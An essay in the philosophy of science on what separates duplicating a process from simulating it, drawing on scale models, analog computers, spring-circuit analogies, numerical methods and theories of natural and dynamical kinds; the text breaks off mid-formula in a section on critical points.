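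Whether a tank of fluid counts as an experiment or a simulation depends on what it is meant to tell us about. Physicists use fluids to study black holes because the equations for the two have important similarities. A tank of fluid doesn't have a black hole's gravity, so using it this way is a simulation by Guala's standard. Evans, Hangleiter and Thébault make a similar distinction in *How to engineer a quantum wavefunction*. In a conventional experiment, the laboratory system is typically of the same material type as the target, whereas in an analogue quantum simulation it is a quantum system of a different material type.

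Winsberg objects that material similarity is too easy to find. An engineer may test the design of a silicon chip by simulating it on a computer whose processor is also silicon. The chip and the processor share a material and some of the same causes, but the test is still a simulation, and it would run just as well on a gallium arsenide processor.

The quantities criterion requires the shared quantity to change in the same way, so it handles this case better than Guala's does. Suppose the voltage at some point in the new chip will rise smoothly from 0 to 1 volt in a nanosecond. The computer calculates a series of numbers, such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and stores each one as a string of high and low voltages. The computer has voltages too, but none of them rises the way the chip's will.

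Wendy Parker replied to Guala and Morgan in 2009 that what matters is whether the two systems are similar in the *relevant* respects, which need not be material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* illustrates her point with the orbits of the planets, which a simulation based on our best celestial mechanics represents more accurately than any experiment could.

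Parker is right about what we can learn from simulations, but her reply doesn't affect whether a simulation duplicates its target. The simulated solar system contains no planets, however good its predictions. A duplicate can also be useless as a source of knowledge. A second storm exactly like the first would duplicate it, but if both arrived at the same hour, the second couldn't help us forecast the first.

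Winsberg's other objection also matters less for duplication than for experiments. On Guala's definition, researchers may not know whether they are doing an experiment, because they may not know whether the same causes are at work. Galileo argued that a weight dropped from a tower on a moving Earth would land at the foot of the tower, just as a weight dropped from the mast of a moving ship lands at the foot of the mast. A critic who doubted that the causes were the same would have had to deny that the ship provided an experiment on the question, which is an odd thing to have to argue about. It is not odd, though, for people to be mistaken about whether a device duplicates a process. Cooley's team could see that their artificial heart moved blood before they found that it was destroying the red cells.

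### A model car in water

Scale models are a harder case for the criterion, because they share quantities with the original but not the values of those quantities. Engineers can study the air flow around a car by putting a small model of it in moving water. To choose the right speed, they use the *Reynolds number*:

Re = speed × length ÷ kinematic viscosity

Kinematic viscosity measures a fluid's internal friction relative to its density. The Reynolds number therefore compares the fluid's tendency to keep moving with the friction that slows it down. At low values, as when honey runs slowly off a spoon, friction dominates and the flow is smooth. At high values, the flow tends to become turbulent.

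Air has a kinematic viscosity of about 0.000015 square metres per second, about fifteen times that of water. A car 4 metres long, with air moving past it at 30 metres per second, has a Reynolds number of 30 × 4 ÷ 0.000015, or 8 million. A 1:10 model, 0.4 metres long, with water moving past it at 20 metres per second, has a Reynolds number of 20 × 0.4 ÷ 0.000001, also 8 million.

Matching the Reynolds number (Re) is enough because size, speed and viscosity appear in the flow equations only in the combination Re when distances are measured in car lengths and speeds as fractions of the oncoming speed. In those units, two flows with the same Re around bodies of the same shape obey the same equations, as long as neither fluid is noticeably compressed. On average, the water breaks away from the model's rear window at the same place as the air breaks away from the car's. Testing the model in air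 would require a speed of 300 metres per second, which is close to the speed of sound, where air compresses and the match fails.

The actual values are very different. Drag is proportional to the fluid's density, the square of the speed and the square of the length. Water is about 830 times as dense as air, so the drag on the model is about 830 × (20/30)² × (1/10)², or 3.7 times the drag on the full-sized car. Events also happen faster around the model. Water travels its length in 0.02 seconds, while air takes 0.13 seconds to travel the length of the car.

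The model fails the criterion if "changing in the same way" means taking the same values at the same times. That reading is too strict, because a mouse's heart beats about ten times as fast as ours and moves a tiny fraction of the blood, but still pumps. The criterion therefore has to allow some rescaling, and how much depends on the target kind. A device that produced a tenth of the normal pressure would still be a pump, but it would not keep an adult patient alive.

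With rescaling allowed, the water duplicates "turbulent flow around a car-shaped body", because it is such a flow, but not "air flow around a car", because it contains no air. It is also a model, since the engineers use its forces to work out the forces on the car. Isabelle Peschard distinguishes what an experiment is about from why people do it. Here, the engineers are directly measuring a flow of water, but they do so to learn about air. A computer program might predict the car's drag more accurately, but unlike the water, it would not push against a finger held in the model's wake.

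The model matches the car only in shape and Reynolds number. At 20 metres per second, the pressure over parts of the model's roof can fall so low that the water boils without being heated, which fills the flow with bubbles of vapour. Air flowing around a real car doesn't form such bubbles, so a model with the right Reynolds number could still have the wrong flow. Engineers can prevent the boiling by pressurizing the water.

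### When a quantity does the representing

In the water channel, speed corresponds to speed and pressure to pressure. Many other devices use one quantity to represent a different one, and these may seem to come closer to duplicating their targets than digital computers do. *Analog Computation and Representation* (Maley, 2020) explains what these devices have in common.

Maley argues that a representation is analog if it represents something by the *amount* of some physical property. As that amount increases, the quantity represented must either always increase or always decrease. In a mercury thermometer, for example, a higher column means a higher temperature. People usually call a representation analog if it varies continuously, but Maley argues that continuity is not essential. The sand in the bottom of an hourglass represents elapsed time by its amount, even though sand comes in separate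 grains. A ticking second hand is also analog because a larger angle means a later time, though its resolution is limited because up to a second can pass before it moves.

Maley supports this with the analog computers of the mid-twentieth century. Some contained a rotating contact that touched one wire after another, making the voltage jump from one level to the next. Engineers included such parts on purpose, to model things that change abruptly. If analog meant continuous, these parts would not have been analog.

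A digital machine represents amounts differently. In binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000. A memory that stores each 1 as a high voltage has three high voltages when it holds 7 and only one when it holds 8, so the larger number doesn't correspond to more of anything physical.

*How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022) adds that a device computes only if its mechanism manipulates the property that does the representing. If an analog computer represents quantities with voltage, warming it changes its temperature, but that change is not part of the computation. When it computes, the size of its voltage follows the size of what it represents, and a digital computer has no physical quantity that does this.

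Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, compare analog and digital machines using an equation for exponential decay, in which a quantity falls at a rate proportional to its size. The analog machine uses an integrator, a circuit that adds up its input over time, and feeds the output back to the input. If the rate is 1 per second and the voltage starts at 1 volt, the voltage falls to about 0.37 volts after one second. The digital program stores the number 1 and subtracts one hundredth of the current value at each step, which gives 0.99, then 0.9801, and about 0.366 after a hundred steps.

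The falling voltage could represent either the concentration of a drug leaving a patient's blood or the voltage of a capacitor losing its charge. By Maley's definition, it is an analog representation in both cases. But the machine shares the relevant quantity only with the capacitor, because the drug's concentration is not a voltage. By the quantities criterion, then, a device can represent a process in an analog way without duplicating it.

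The mercury in a thermometer takes on the temperature of the room, so it shares the quantity it is used to measure. But the height of the column, not the mercury's own temperature, represents the room's temperature, and the room doesn't share that height.

Analog computers need not even run at the original's speed. Ulmann and colleagues report that some current machines integrate between about a hundred and ten thousand times faster than in the simple one-second case, and that single-chip systems can exceed a million times. The speed-up is convenient for solving equations, but a machine that had to replace the original, like the model neurons in hybrid circuits, would have to run at the right speed.

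### Which quantities must match

An electric pump and a heart both raise the pressure of blood, but only the heart does so by raising the calcium concentration in muscle cells. If a duplicate must have every physical quantity in the original, the electric pump doesn't duplicate pumping. That requirement is as unreasonable as requiring the pump to have all of the heart's causal powers.

Limiting the criterion to pressure and flow helps, but not enough. A BiVACOR running at constant speed produces both, but they don't rise and fall with each beat as they do in a natural heart. We can count the BiVACOR as a pump only if we consider average pressure and flow and ignore the beat, and the only good reason to do that is that the organs' supply depends on the average.

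The criterion is also too loose. A loudspeaker playing a recorded heartbeat can make the air pressure at a listener's ear vary just as it would if she were using a stethoscope, but the loudspeaker doesn't pump anything. Requiring the sound to respond to interventions wouldn't solve the problem. A recording would fail that test, since it stays the same when the patient runs upstairs, but if a microphone on his chest drove the loudspeaker live, the sound would speed up with his heart and the loudspeaker still wouldn't pump anything.

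Also requiring the pressure to come from the same source would exclude the loudspeaker, whose sound comes from a vibrating cone instead of heart valves and moving blood. Unfortunately, it would also exclude every electric pump, because its pressure doesn't come from muscle.

A better solution is to say that pumping concerns the pressure of blood in the vessels, not the pressure of air at someone's ear. The live loudspeaker then duplicates the sound of a heart but not its pumping, which seems right. But this solution picks out blood pressure because that pressure pushes blood through the body. The quantities criterion by itself doesn't explain why blood pressure counts and air pressure doesn't, so it has to be combined with the causal-powers criterion.

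The criterion also raises the question of what makes two quantities the same. Matching units are not enough, because energy and torque (the twisting effect of a force) have the same units, newton-metres, but are different quantities. A shared name is not enough either, because someone could define the "swing" of a system as the distance of the weight if the system is a spring and as the charge if it is a circuit. The spring and the circuit would then share a quantity, but only because of the definition.

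One way to exclude such inventions is to connect the two systems. If a pipe joins two tanks of water, their pressures even out. So do the pressures of air and water separated by a loose rubber sheet, and the temperatures of two objects that touch. But a stretched spring can't be joined directly to a charged capacitor so that their "swings" even out. Something like a motor has to convert one kind of change into the other. It seems reasonable to say that two systems share a quantity if one can act on the other through it without such a converter. This test is only rough, and it doesn't show whether the shared quantity matters to the target kind.

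### Electromagnetic theories of consciousness

Pumping needs pressure because pressure moves blood. Some theories of consciousness hold that experience also needs a particular physical quantity. In the early 2000s, the geneticist Johnjoe McFadden and the neuroscientist Susan Pockett separately proposed that conscious experience is located in the brain's electromagnetic field. Currents in and around neurons produce this field, and the contributions of many neurons add up at each point in the brain. According to Pockett, an experience is identical to a certain pattern in the field. McFadden also thinks the field influences neurons that are already close to firing.

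If either theory is right, a digital simulation of a brain isn't conscious merely because it calculates the brain's electromagnetic field correctly, since it stores the field strengths as numbers. The computer has its own electromagnetic field, but the shape of that field depends on the computer's wiring and the timing of its circuits, and needn't resemble the shape of the brain's field.

The theories also conflict with Chalmers's principle. Suppose the field shifts the timing of spikes, as the experiments on slices of rat cortex suggest. Chips in place of neurons could measure one another's activity, calculate the shift the field would have caused, and fire at the adjusted times. Such a brain could keep the causal organization of the original neurons without having the same field. Chalmers would say its experience stays the same, whereas Pockett would have to say it changes or disappears.

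In Pockett's version, an experience is nothing more than a pattern in a field, so equipment that reproduced the pattern exactly would reproduce the experience, even if it were only playing back a recording. Playing back the field would therefore be enough for pain, even though playing back a heartbeat pumps no blood. McFadden could avoid this result by requiring that the field also influence neurons.

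The evidence for these theories is thin. Conscious states go with certain large-scale electrical rhythms, but neurons firing together produce these rhythms, so the firing could be what matters. In 1951 Karl Lashley and his colleagues tried to separate the two by putting gold foil or gold pins into the visual cortex of monkeys, which should have distorted the electrical fields that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler believed were responsible for seeing shapes. The monkeys could still tell shapes apart. This counts against Köhler's view and, to some extent, against any theory on which the field guides behaviour. It counts less against Pockett's, because the monkeys' choices don't show what they experienced.

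Electromagnetic fields are also everywhere, including around objects that presumably aren't conscious, such as toasters. Field theorists answer that only fields with a suitable pattern are conscious, but then they need to explain why the pattern has to be in an electromagnetic field. McFadden argues that a field unifies information because many signals combine at the same place, while the information in neurons is spread over separate cells. Sound has this property too, since the pressure waves from all the instruments in an orchestra add up at every point in the hall. So either a sufficiently complex pattern of sound could also be conscious, or field theorists still need to explain what is special about electromagnetism.

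## Obeying the same equations

The equations criterion counts a copy as a duplicate if its physical quantities change according to the same equations as the original's, even if the quantities themselves are different. The usual example is a weight on a spring, slowed by friction, and the analogous electrical circuit, which has resistance.

### A spring and its circuit

A weight on a spring obeys

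m x″ + c x′ + k x = 0

where x′ is the weight's velocity, x″ its acceleration, and c the strength of the friction. The circuit obeys

L q″ + R q′ + q/C = 0

where R is the resistance. The two equations have the same form, and suitable parts also give them the same numbers:

| Weight on a spring | Circuit |
|---|---|
| distance from rest, x | charge, q |
| velocity, x′ | current, q′ |
| mass, m = 1 kg | inductance, L = 1 H |
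| friction, c = 0.4 kg/s | resistance, R = 0.4 Ω |
| stiffness, k = 4 N/m | 1/C = 4, since C = 0.25 F |
| applied force | applied voltage |
| energy of motion, ½m(x′)² | energy in the coil's magnetic field, ½L(q′)² |
| energy in the spring, ½kx² | energy in the capacitor, ½q²/C |

Both systems have a natural frequency of 2 radians per second, so a full swing takes about 3.2 seconds. Both have a damping ratio of 0.1, or a tenth of the friction or resistance that would just prevent them from swinging. A weight pulled 10 centimetres from rest and released comes back to 5.3 centimetres after one swing and 2.8 after two. A starting charge of 0.1 coulombs comes back to 0.053 and then 0.028.

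The circuit even shares one physical quantity with the spring, because each starts with 0.02 joules of energy and turns it into heat at the same rate. But the circuit isn't a weight on a spring. Taping another kilogram to the weight makes each swing take about 41 per cent longer, whereas putting a kilogram on top of the coil doesn't change the circuit's oscillation.

In *Linear Systems and Review*, a chapter of The Feynman Lectures on Physics, Richard Feynman explains how engineers can use such circuits to design a car. Coils represent the inertia of the wheels, capacitors the springs, and resistors the shock absorbers. A generator supplies a voltage that represents a bumpy road, and the charge on a capacitor shows how much the left wheel jiggles. If the wheel jiggles too much, the engineer turns a dial instead of fitting a new shock absorber. Such a circuit is an analog computer, and it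 is useful because it is easier to build and adjust than a car.

Electrical parts can also be matched with mechanical ones differently from the table. In 1933 the physicist Floyd Firestone proposed a scheme in which force corresponds to current and mass to capacitance. It uses a circuit with the parts side by side instead of in a row, and the coil corresponds to the spring. So a coil can take the place of either the weight or the spring, depending on how an engineer connects it.

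### Analogies between laws

Physicists knew long before analog computers that unrelated things could follow the same mathematics. In 1842 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, noticed that the equations for steady heat flow matched those for electrical attraction. For instance, doubling the distance from a small, steady source of heat deep inside a large block halves the excess temperature, just as doubling the distance from a small electric charge halves the electrical potential. A physicist who has solved a problem about heat can replace "temperature" with "potential" and have the solution to a problem about electricity.

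In the 1850s James Clerk Maxwell called this a *physical analogy*, a partial similarity between the laws of two sciences that allows each to illustrate the other. He observed that physicists thought heat passed between neighbouring parts of a material, but that electrical attraction acted directly between distant bodies. Someone who knew only the formulas couldn't have told the two apart. When Maxwell compared electrical forces to the flow of a fluid, he warned that the fluid was imaginary.

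About a century later, Feynman made the same observation in a lecture excerpted in *Zitate von Richard Feynman*, a German page of quotations. "The equations for many different physical situations have exactly the same appearance," he said, so someone who has studied one subject already knows many of the solutions in another. *Analogical reasoning and modeling in the sciences* describes analogical reasoning as retrieving a familiar case, matching its parts to those of a new one, and transferring further structure and content. Shared equations justify transferring solutions to the new case, but not everything else about the familiar one.

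The philosopher of science Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, called the relation *nomic isomorphism*, meaning that two sets of laws have the same form. He compared electric current in a wire with liquid flowing smoothly through a pipe. The current is proportional to the voltage difference between the ends of the wire, and the flow to the pressure difference between the ends of the pipe. Doubling the length halves both. But doubling the radius multiplies the current by 4 and the flow by 16, so the two systems obey the same law only as long as their radii stay fixed.

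Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of analogy in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). A *formal analogy* holds between two systems if the same mathematics applies to both. A *material analogy* holds if they also resemble each other in ways people can recognize without the mathematics, as an echo resembles a reflection in a mirror. Hesse thought only material analogies give scientists a reason to expect further similarities, because people usually discover a formal analogy after they have a theory of each system.

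Water flowing around a model car has both a formal and a material analogy with air flowing around a real one, since both are fluids moving past a solid body. The circuit has a formal analogy with the spring but very little material analogy. By the equations criterion, the formal analogy is enough to make the circuit a duplicate of the spring.

### Obeying an equation and solving it

The charge in the circuit obeys the spring's equation in the same sense as the weight does, because both change at the rate the equation gives. Unlike the circuit and the spring, a digital program has to calculate that rate, and the numbers it stores follow a *difference equation*, a rule for getting from one step to the next.

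The simplest such rule is Euler's forward method. For a spring without friction and a step of length h, it is

new x = x + h x′

new x′ = x′ − h ω² x

where ω is the natural frequency. Suppose ω is 2, h is 0.1 seconds, and the weight starts at rest at x = 1. After one step, the stored position is still 1, because the velocity was 0, but the velocity is now −0.4. The energy of a one-kilogram weight, ½(x′)² + 2x², has risen from 2 to 2.08. In general, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + ω²h², which here is 1.04. After 100 steps, or ten seconds of the spring's time, the calculated energy is about 50 times what it was at the start, and the calculated swings are seven times as wide. A real spring without friction would keep the same energy.

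With friction from the table included and steps of 0.1 seconds, the method's error adds energy over each swing as fast as the friction removes it, so the calculated weight swings forever. The real weight loses almost half the width of its swing every 3.2 seconds.

Shorter steps reduce the error. With steps of a thousandth of a second, the energy of the frictionless spring grows by only 0.4 per cent per second, though after ten minutes it is still 11 times too large. Better methods do much more. A fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which combines four estimates of the rate of change at each step, loses less than a millionth of the energy per step even when h is 0.1. For this equation, there is also an exact rule:

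new x = x cos(ωh) + (x′/ω) sin(ωh)

With a matching rule for velocity, it gives the right position at every step, apart from rounding. Solving an equation is therefore not inherently less accurate than obeying it.

Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007), in *Computing the Perfect Model*, judge a computation by whether it is faithful to a mathematical model and a simulation by whether it directly mimics a process. The exact rule computes the frictionless equation perfectly but would mimic a rusty spring badly. Neither kind of accuracy shows whether anything in the computer obeys the equation.

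A computer simulating a weight on a spring can contain a physical quantity that follows the weight's position. The usual reason for saying that nothing in the computer obeys the spring's equation is that it stores the position as a string of high and low voltages, none of which rises and falls as the weight does. But several voltages together can determine a quantity that does. For example, if four memory cells hold a number from 0 to 15, that number is a total, E, of 8 if the first voltage is high, 4 if the second is, 2 if the third is and 1 if the fourth is. The value of E depends only on the physical state of the computer. With enough cells and a good method, a quantity like E can follow the spring's curve as closely as anyone likes. The philosopher David Lewis recognized in 1971 that digital machines represent numbers with quantities of this kind, which depend arithmetically on several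 simpler ones.

If E counts as one of the computer's own physical variables, then the computer obeys the spring's equation too, at least from step to step. Someone who wants to count the circuit, but not the program, as a duplicate has to exclude E. The best way is to require the variable to be the *amount* of a single physical quantity, as Maley does for analog representations. This allows charge but excludes E, which combines several voltages.

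Smoothness wouldn't be a good reason to exclude E, because charge also comes in separate units. A charge of 0.1 coulombs is that of about 600 million billion electrons. With better numerical methods, the equations criterion therefore still distinguishes the circuit from the program, but only if we add a restriction from outside the criterion on which quantities count.

An observer who only wants to read off the position can ignore this difference. *Heads or Tails* (2025) defines a simulation relative to an observer, who has a model of the target and a rule for translating the simulator's states into the target's. The simulation succeeds if the translated states occur with the same or nearly the same probabilities as the states in the observer's model. A program that picks a number from 1 to 100 at random could simulate a fair coin for someone who reads 1 to 50 as heads. By this definition,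 both the circuit and the computer can simulate the spring, because an observer can translate either charge or E into centimetres.

### Trenholme on analog and symbolic simulation

Trenholme (1994), in *Analog Simulation*, distinguishes the circuit from the program in another way. He argues that the difference between analog and *symbolic* simulation is more fundamental than the difference between analog and digital representation.

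In an analog simulation, the causes and effects in one process match those in another, at least closely. Stretching the spring produces a force, the force changes the velocity, and the velocity changes the stretch. In the circuit, charge on the capacitor produces a voltage, the voltage changes the current, and the current changes the charge. Outside interventions on the two systems also match. Holding the weight 5 centimetres from its rest position corresponds to opening a switch when the capacitor holds 0.05 coulombs. When the experimenter releases the weight or closes the switch, the oscillation resumes from there.

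In a symbolic simulation, the states of the computer correspond to steps of reasoning within a theory, and the theory applies to the target. A program can therefore skip states or work through them in reverse, which neither the spring nor the circuit can do. For a weight that starts at rest at x = 1 on a frictionless spring, the theory gives x = cos(ωt). A program can use this formula to calculate the position at 100 seconds without calculating any earlier position, or to work backwards from the 100th second to the 50th. The circuit can reach the state that corresponds to 100 seconds only by going through the states before it.

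Trenholme thinks we can describe how an analog simulation works without mentioning what anybody means by it. He suggests that *naturalistic* analog simulations could help explain how animals adapt their behaviour, as an alternative to representational explanations. For example, a dog sees a ball roll behind a wall and turns its head towards the far end just as the ball comes out. If the sight of the ball started a process in the dog's brain that ran in parallel with the rolling, that process could time the turn without anyone having to interpret it.

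People need theories to build analog simulations too, but the circuit's behavior doesn't depend on those theories. An engineer who chooses a 0.25-farad capacitor to match a spring uses the equations for both the spring and the circuit to find the match. If a storm happened to connect the same parts in a loop, the charge would oscillate in the same way.

A more serious difficulty is that many programs don't skip ahead. In a step-by-step program, such as one that uses Euler's method, the stored velocity affects the next stored position, and the stored position affects the next stored velocity. If the engineer forces the velocity to zero, the later positions change accordingly. As Chalmers would point out, such a program has a causal structure that nearly matches the spring's, although it also works through a theory. Trenholme's distinction therefore separates the circuit clearly from the cosine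 formula but much less clearly from Euler's method. The distinction also doesn't show that the circuit is a duplicate. An analog simulation in his sense needs only a matching causal structure, so the circuit would qualify even though it can't support a weight.

### Limits of a shared equation

Systems obey their equations only within a certain range. A spring pulled too hard stays stretched or breaks, and too high a voltage destroys a capacitor's insulation. Feynman gives the example of a pendulum, which obeys the spring's equation only for small swings. If it swings to 90 degrees on each side, each swing takes about 18 per cent longer than the equation predicts.

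Even the friction term is an idealization, and the circuit obeys the spring's equation better than many springs do. According to The Feynman Lectures on Physics, friction proportional to velocity is difficult to arrange in a mechanical system, while resistance in most metals follows the corresponding law very accurately. The force of ordinary rubbing stays about the same at any speed. If the spring in the table had a constant rubbing force of 0.02 newtons instead, its swings would shrink from 10 centimetres to 8, 6, 4 and 2, and then it would stop, whereas the circuit's swings would shrink by the same fraction each time.

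A defender of the criterion can reasonably ask for a match only within the range that matters, but the equation doesn't determine that range. On a gentle road, the circuit for the car may reproduce the wheel's movement almost perfectly. In a deep pothole, the real wheel hits the end of its travel, while the charge on an ordinary capacitor keeps rising. Whether this mismatch matters depends on whether the target kind is "suspension on an ordinary road" or "suspension" in general.

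A system also obeys different equations at different levels of description. The spring's equation treats the whole weight as one moving point. A finer description would follow waves travelling along the coils, and an even finer one would follow the atoms. When a computer runs Euler's method, its stored numbers follow the difference equation, while the voltages in its transistors follow circuit equations that apply whatever program it is running. At the level of atoms, the spring, the circuit and the computer obey the same general laws of quantum mechanics as every other physical system, so sharing those laws can't be enough to make one process a duplicate of another.

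The criterion therefore needs a grain, as the causal-powers criterion does. It also needs the requirement that Kanai and Ma place on codes, which here means that the chosen variable must keep obeying the equation after unplanned disturbances. This excludes variables devised to fit a single run.

Two systems can match perfectly in their internal behavior and still affect other things differently. The same equation describes the weight's position and the circuit's charge over time, but only the weight would hit a hand in its path.

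Even if the equation was incomplete without a term for the force on the hand, adding one would not make the circuit exert that force. The circuit can match the new term only with a voltage across another electrical part. To affect the hand, it needs a device that converts voltage into force.

Engineers have built such devices. In 1991 Nesbitt Hagood and Andreas von Flotow studied structures fitted with piezoelectric material, which produces a voltage when bent and exerts a force when a voltage is applied. They connected the material to a coil and a resistor and tuned the circuit to the structure's own vibration. The circuit then reduced the vibration much as an extra weight on a spring would have. Like a model neuron with an electrode, the circuit and the piezoelectric material together did the job of the missing part, in this case the weight and spring. The shared equation explains why the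 circuit worked once connected, but without the piezoelectric material it would have had no effect on the structure.

### When the target kind is an oscillator

The equations criterion works best when the equation defines the kind of thing being reproduced. For example, a *damped harmonic oscillator* is a system in which some quantity obeys the equation for a spring with friction. The weight's position and the circuit's charge both obey it, so the circuit is a real oscillator even though nothing in it stretches. The circuit duplicates the spring's oscillation but not its ability to hold up a weight.

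Physicists and engineers have good reasons for classifying systems as oscillators, even though any equation could define a kind made up of whatever obeys it. Oscillators do things that other systems don't. One is *resonance*, a strong response to pushes that come at the right rhythm. A steady force of 0.4 newtons holds the weight described in the table 10 centimetres from its rest position. If the force alternates at the spring's natural frequency, the swings build up to about 50 centimetres on each side. Likewise, a steady 0.4 volts holds 0.1 coulombs on the capacitor, and an alternating 0.4 volts at the same frequency drives the charge up to about 0.5 coulombs.

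The circuit's resonance is useful in itself, whether or not anyone interprets it as the motion of a spring. Feynman describes a radio that receives one station at 780 kilohertz and another at 550. Both signals push charge back and forth in the circuit, but the one near the circuit's natural frequency produces a much larger oscillation. Changing the capacitance tunes the circuit to the other station. A heavy weight on a spring couldn't do this job because it would barely move at such frequencies, but the circuit still resonates in exactly the same sense as the weight does.

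Digital programs are harder to classify. Many modern radios measure the incoming signal at regular intervals and pick out the station with a program, which applies a difference equation that strengthens some frequencies and weakens others so that the listener hears only the station she wants. The program and its converters really select a station, even if no charge in the memory oscillates as it would in a tuned circuit.

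Whether the program also contains an oscillator depends on how strict the definition is. If an oscillator is anything whose own rule of change makes it go back and forth regularly, then a program that steps a stored number up and down contains one, and so do the two people raising and lowering flags. Engineers often use the word this way, as when they call a digital device that generates the values of a wave a "numerically controlled oscillator". If an oscillator must contain a single physical quantity whose amount obeys the differential equation, the tuned circuit qualifies but the stored number doesn't. Either kind works for a clock that only has to count seconds.

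## Whether systems with the same equations form one natural kind

Any equation defines a class of things that obey it, but knowing that something belongs to a class usually reveals little else about it. If three things in a handbag are blue, that is no reason to expect the fourth to be. Copper is a *natural kind*, a class whose members share enough that people can apply what they learn from some of them to the rest. If three samples of copper conduct electricity, the fourth almost certainly will too. Realists about kinds think this works because such categories track real similarities, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* gives water, dogs and hurricanes as examples.

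The equations criterion would look stronger if all systems that obey the same equation formed a natural kind. A copy that obeyed the original's equation would then resemble it in ways that matter to science, beyond sharing its mathematical description.

### Boyd's property clusters

In the late 1980s the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Tigers, for example, have stripes, retractable claws and a certain skull shape. A tiger may lack some of these, but tigers breed with each other and their shared genes make them grow in similar ways, so someone who sees the stripes can expect the claws. In *Scientific kinds*, Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014) say that Boyd's theory is becoming the received view, but object that it neglects many kinds.

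Damped oscillators have a cluster of properties too, including resonance and swings that shrink by the same fraction each time. But the weight on a spring has these properties because steel pulls back when stretched, and the circuit has them because of electric and magnetic fields. Nothing keeps springs and circuits alike in the way that breeding keeps tigers alike. Mathematically, anything that obeys the equation must also have all of these properties, so no mechanism is needed to explain why they occur together.

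A defender of Boyd could describe the mechanism in springs and circuits more abstractly, as something that pulls a quantity back towards its resting value and something else that carries it past that value. That would make springs and circuits one kind, but a "mechanism" described this abstractly only restates the equation in words.

Other philosophers drop the requirement of a mechanism. Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for a natural kind, and that what matters is how stably the properties cluster. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, thinks Boyd described how some natural kinds come about, not what it is to be one. For Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, the properties of a kind are linked as causes and effects in recurring processes. Oscillators meet this standard fairly well. Low friction makes a spring's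 oscillations die away slowly and strengthens its resonance, and low resistance has the same effects in a circuit.

### Jantzen's dynamical kinds

The philosopher Benjamin Jantzen's theory suits such cases better. In *Dynamical Kinds and their Discovery*, Jantzen (2016) classifies systems by the interventions that *commute* with their evolution over time, meaning that intervening and then waiting leads to the same state as waiting and then intervening. He calls such an intervention a *dynamical symmetry* of the system.

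Take a colony of 100 bacteria that doubles every hour, and suppose an experimenter waits two hours:

| Intervention | Intervene, then wait | Wait, then intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Triple the colony | 300, then 1,200 | 400, then 1,200 |
| Add 50 bacteria | 150, then 600 | 400, then 450 |

Tripling is a symmetry of this colony and adding 50 is not. In general, if φ(x, t) is the state that a system reaches from x after a time t, an intervention σ is a symmetry when

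φ(σ(x), t) = σ(φ(x, t))

for every x and every t. Exponential growth follows the equation dx/dt = rx, so a colony that starts at x has grown to xe^(rt) after a time t. Multiplying by k before or after the wait gives kxe^(rt) either way. Jantzen points out that multiplications are the only interventions that pass.

A *dynamical kind* is a class of systems that have the same symmetries, combining in the same way when an experimenter applies one after another. Jantzen excludes the trivial case in which every intervention is a symmetry, as when no variable affects another. The growth rate r doesn't affect the result for bacteria, so a colony that doubles every day belongs to the same kind as one that doubles every hour, and so does a drug leaving the blood, for which r is negative. Someone who knows only that a system belongs to this kind can predict that starting with three times as much will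 leave three times as much at every later moment, but not whether the amount will grow or shrink.

Real colonies run out of room. In the *logistic* model, growth slows as the population x approaches a limit K:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

Tripling is no longer a symmetry, because a nearly full dish can't hold three times as many bacteria. The interventions that do commute with growth are those that multiply the ratio of the population to the remaining room. Suppose a dish has room for 1,000 bacteria and contains 200, a ratio of 1 to 4, and this ratio doubles every hour. Quadrupling the ratio gives 500 bacteria, which grow to 800 in two hours. Waiting two hours first also gives 500, and quadrupling the ratio then gives 800.

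These symmetries depend on K, so Jantzen puts populations with different limits in different kinds, even though they all follow the logistic equation. This distinction seems too fine, and it disappears if the experimenter measures each population as a fraction of its limit. Oscillators raise the same problem. A steel spring and a circuit with matching parameters share all their symmetries if the experimenter pairs distance with charge. A second steel spring of different stiffness shares only some of them, unless the experimenter also rescales its velocity. The choice of variables may therefore put the first spring in the same kind as the circuit but in a different kind from the second spring.

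Jantzen mainly wants to sort systems before anyone knows their equations. An experimenter runs each system twice, using the same two starting values for both systems, and plots the values from the second run against those from the first. For exponential growth, the points lie on a straight line through zero. If the two systems' points follow different curves, the systems differ in kind. His algorithm fits one curve to all the points and a separate curve to each system's points. It classifies the systems as different if the joint curve fits worse than the separate curves by more than measurement error can explain.

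He tried the algorithm on simulated populations with random errors added. When it classified two populations as different, it was nearly always right, and large differences in growth rate seldom caused errors. It was more likely to miss a real difference when two growth laws produced similar curves. In a comparison of populations with limits of 100 and 90, it was right more than 80 per cent of the time until the typical error exceeded 12 per cent of the range of the measurements. With two competing species, it also did badly when the data were very clean. The two systems' points then didn't overlap, so one flexible curve could fit both sets, a problem that adding some noise solved.

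The algorithm can show that two systems differ in kind but can't prove that they are the same kind, since nobody can try every possible intervention. The tests covered only simulated systems with simple equations. In 2019 Jantzen applied the theory to a biological dispute about whether natural selection acts on groups as well as on individuals. In standard models of selection, multiplying every type's fitness by the same number is a symmetry, and he worked out when a population of groups has that symmetry too. He admitted that finding all the symmetries of a set of differential equations is usually hard, and that he knew of no systematic method for rules that work in separate steps.

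Jantzen suggests that scientists could validate a simulation by using his test to check whether it has the same type of dynamics as its target. If he is right, a good simulation of a fish population can belong to the same dynamical kind as the fish, provided that its stored numbers respond to interventions in the same way. But simulated fish can't be eaten, so a copy can share a dynamical kind with the original without being a duplicate for every purpose.

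### Fluids and magnets

Physicists have a well-tested case in which very different materials behave alike. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, describes what happens when someone heats water in a closed container. Liquid and vapour exist side by side, and the liquid is denser. As the temperature rises, the difference in density shrinks, and at about 647 kelvin (374 °C) it vanishes. This is water's *critical point*. Carbon dioxide reaches its own at only 304 kelvin. Near the critical point, the difference in density, Ψ, follows the rule

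Ψ ∝ ε^β

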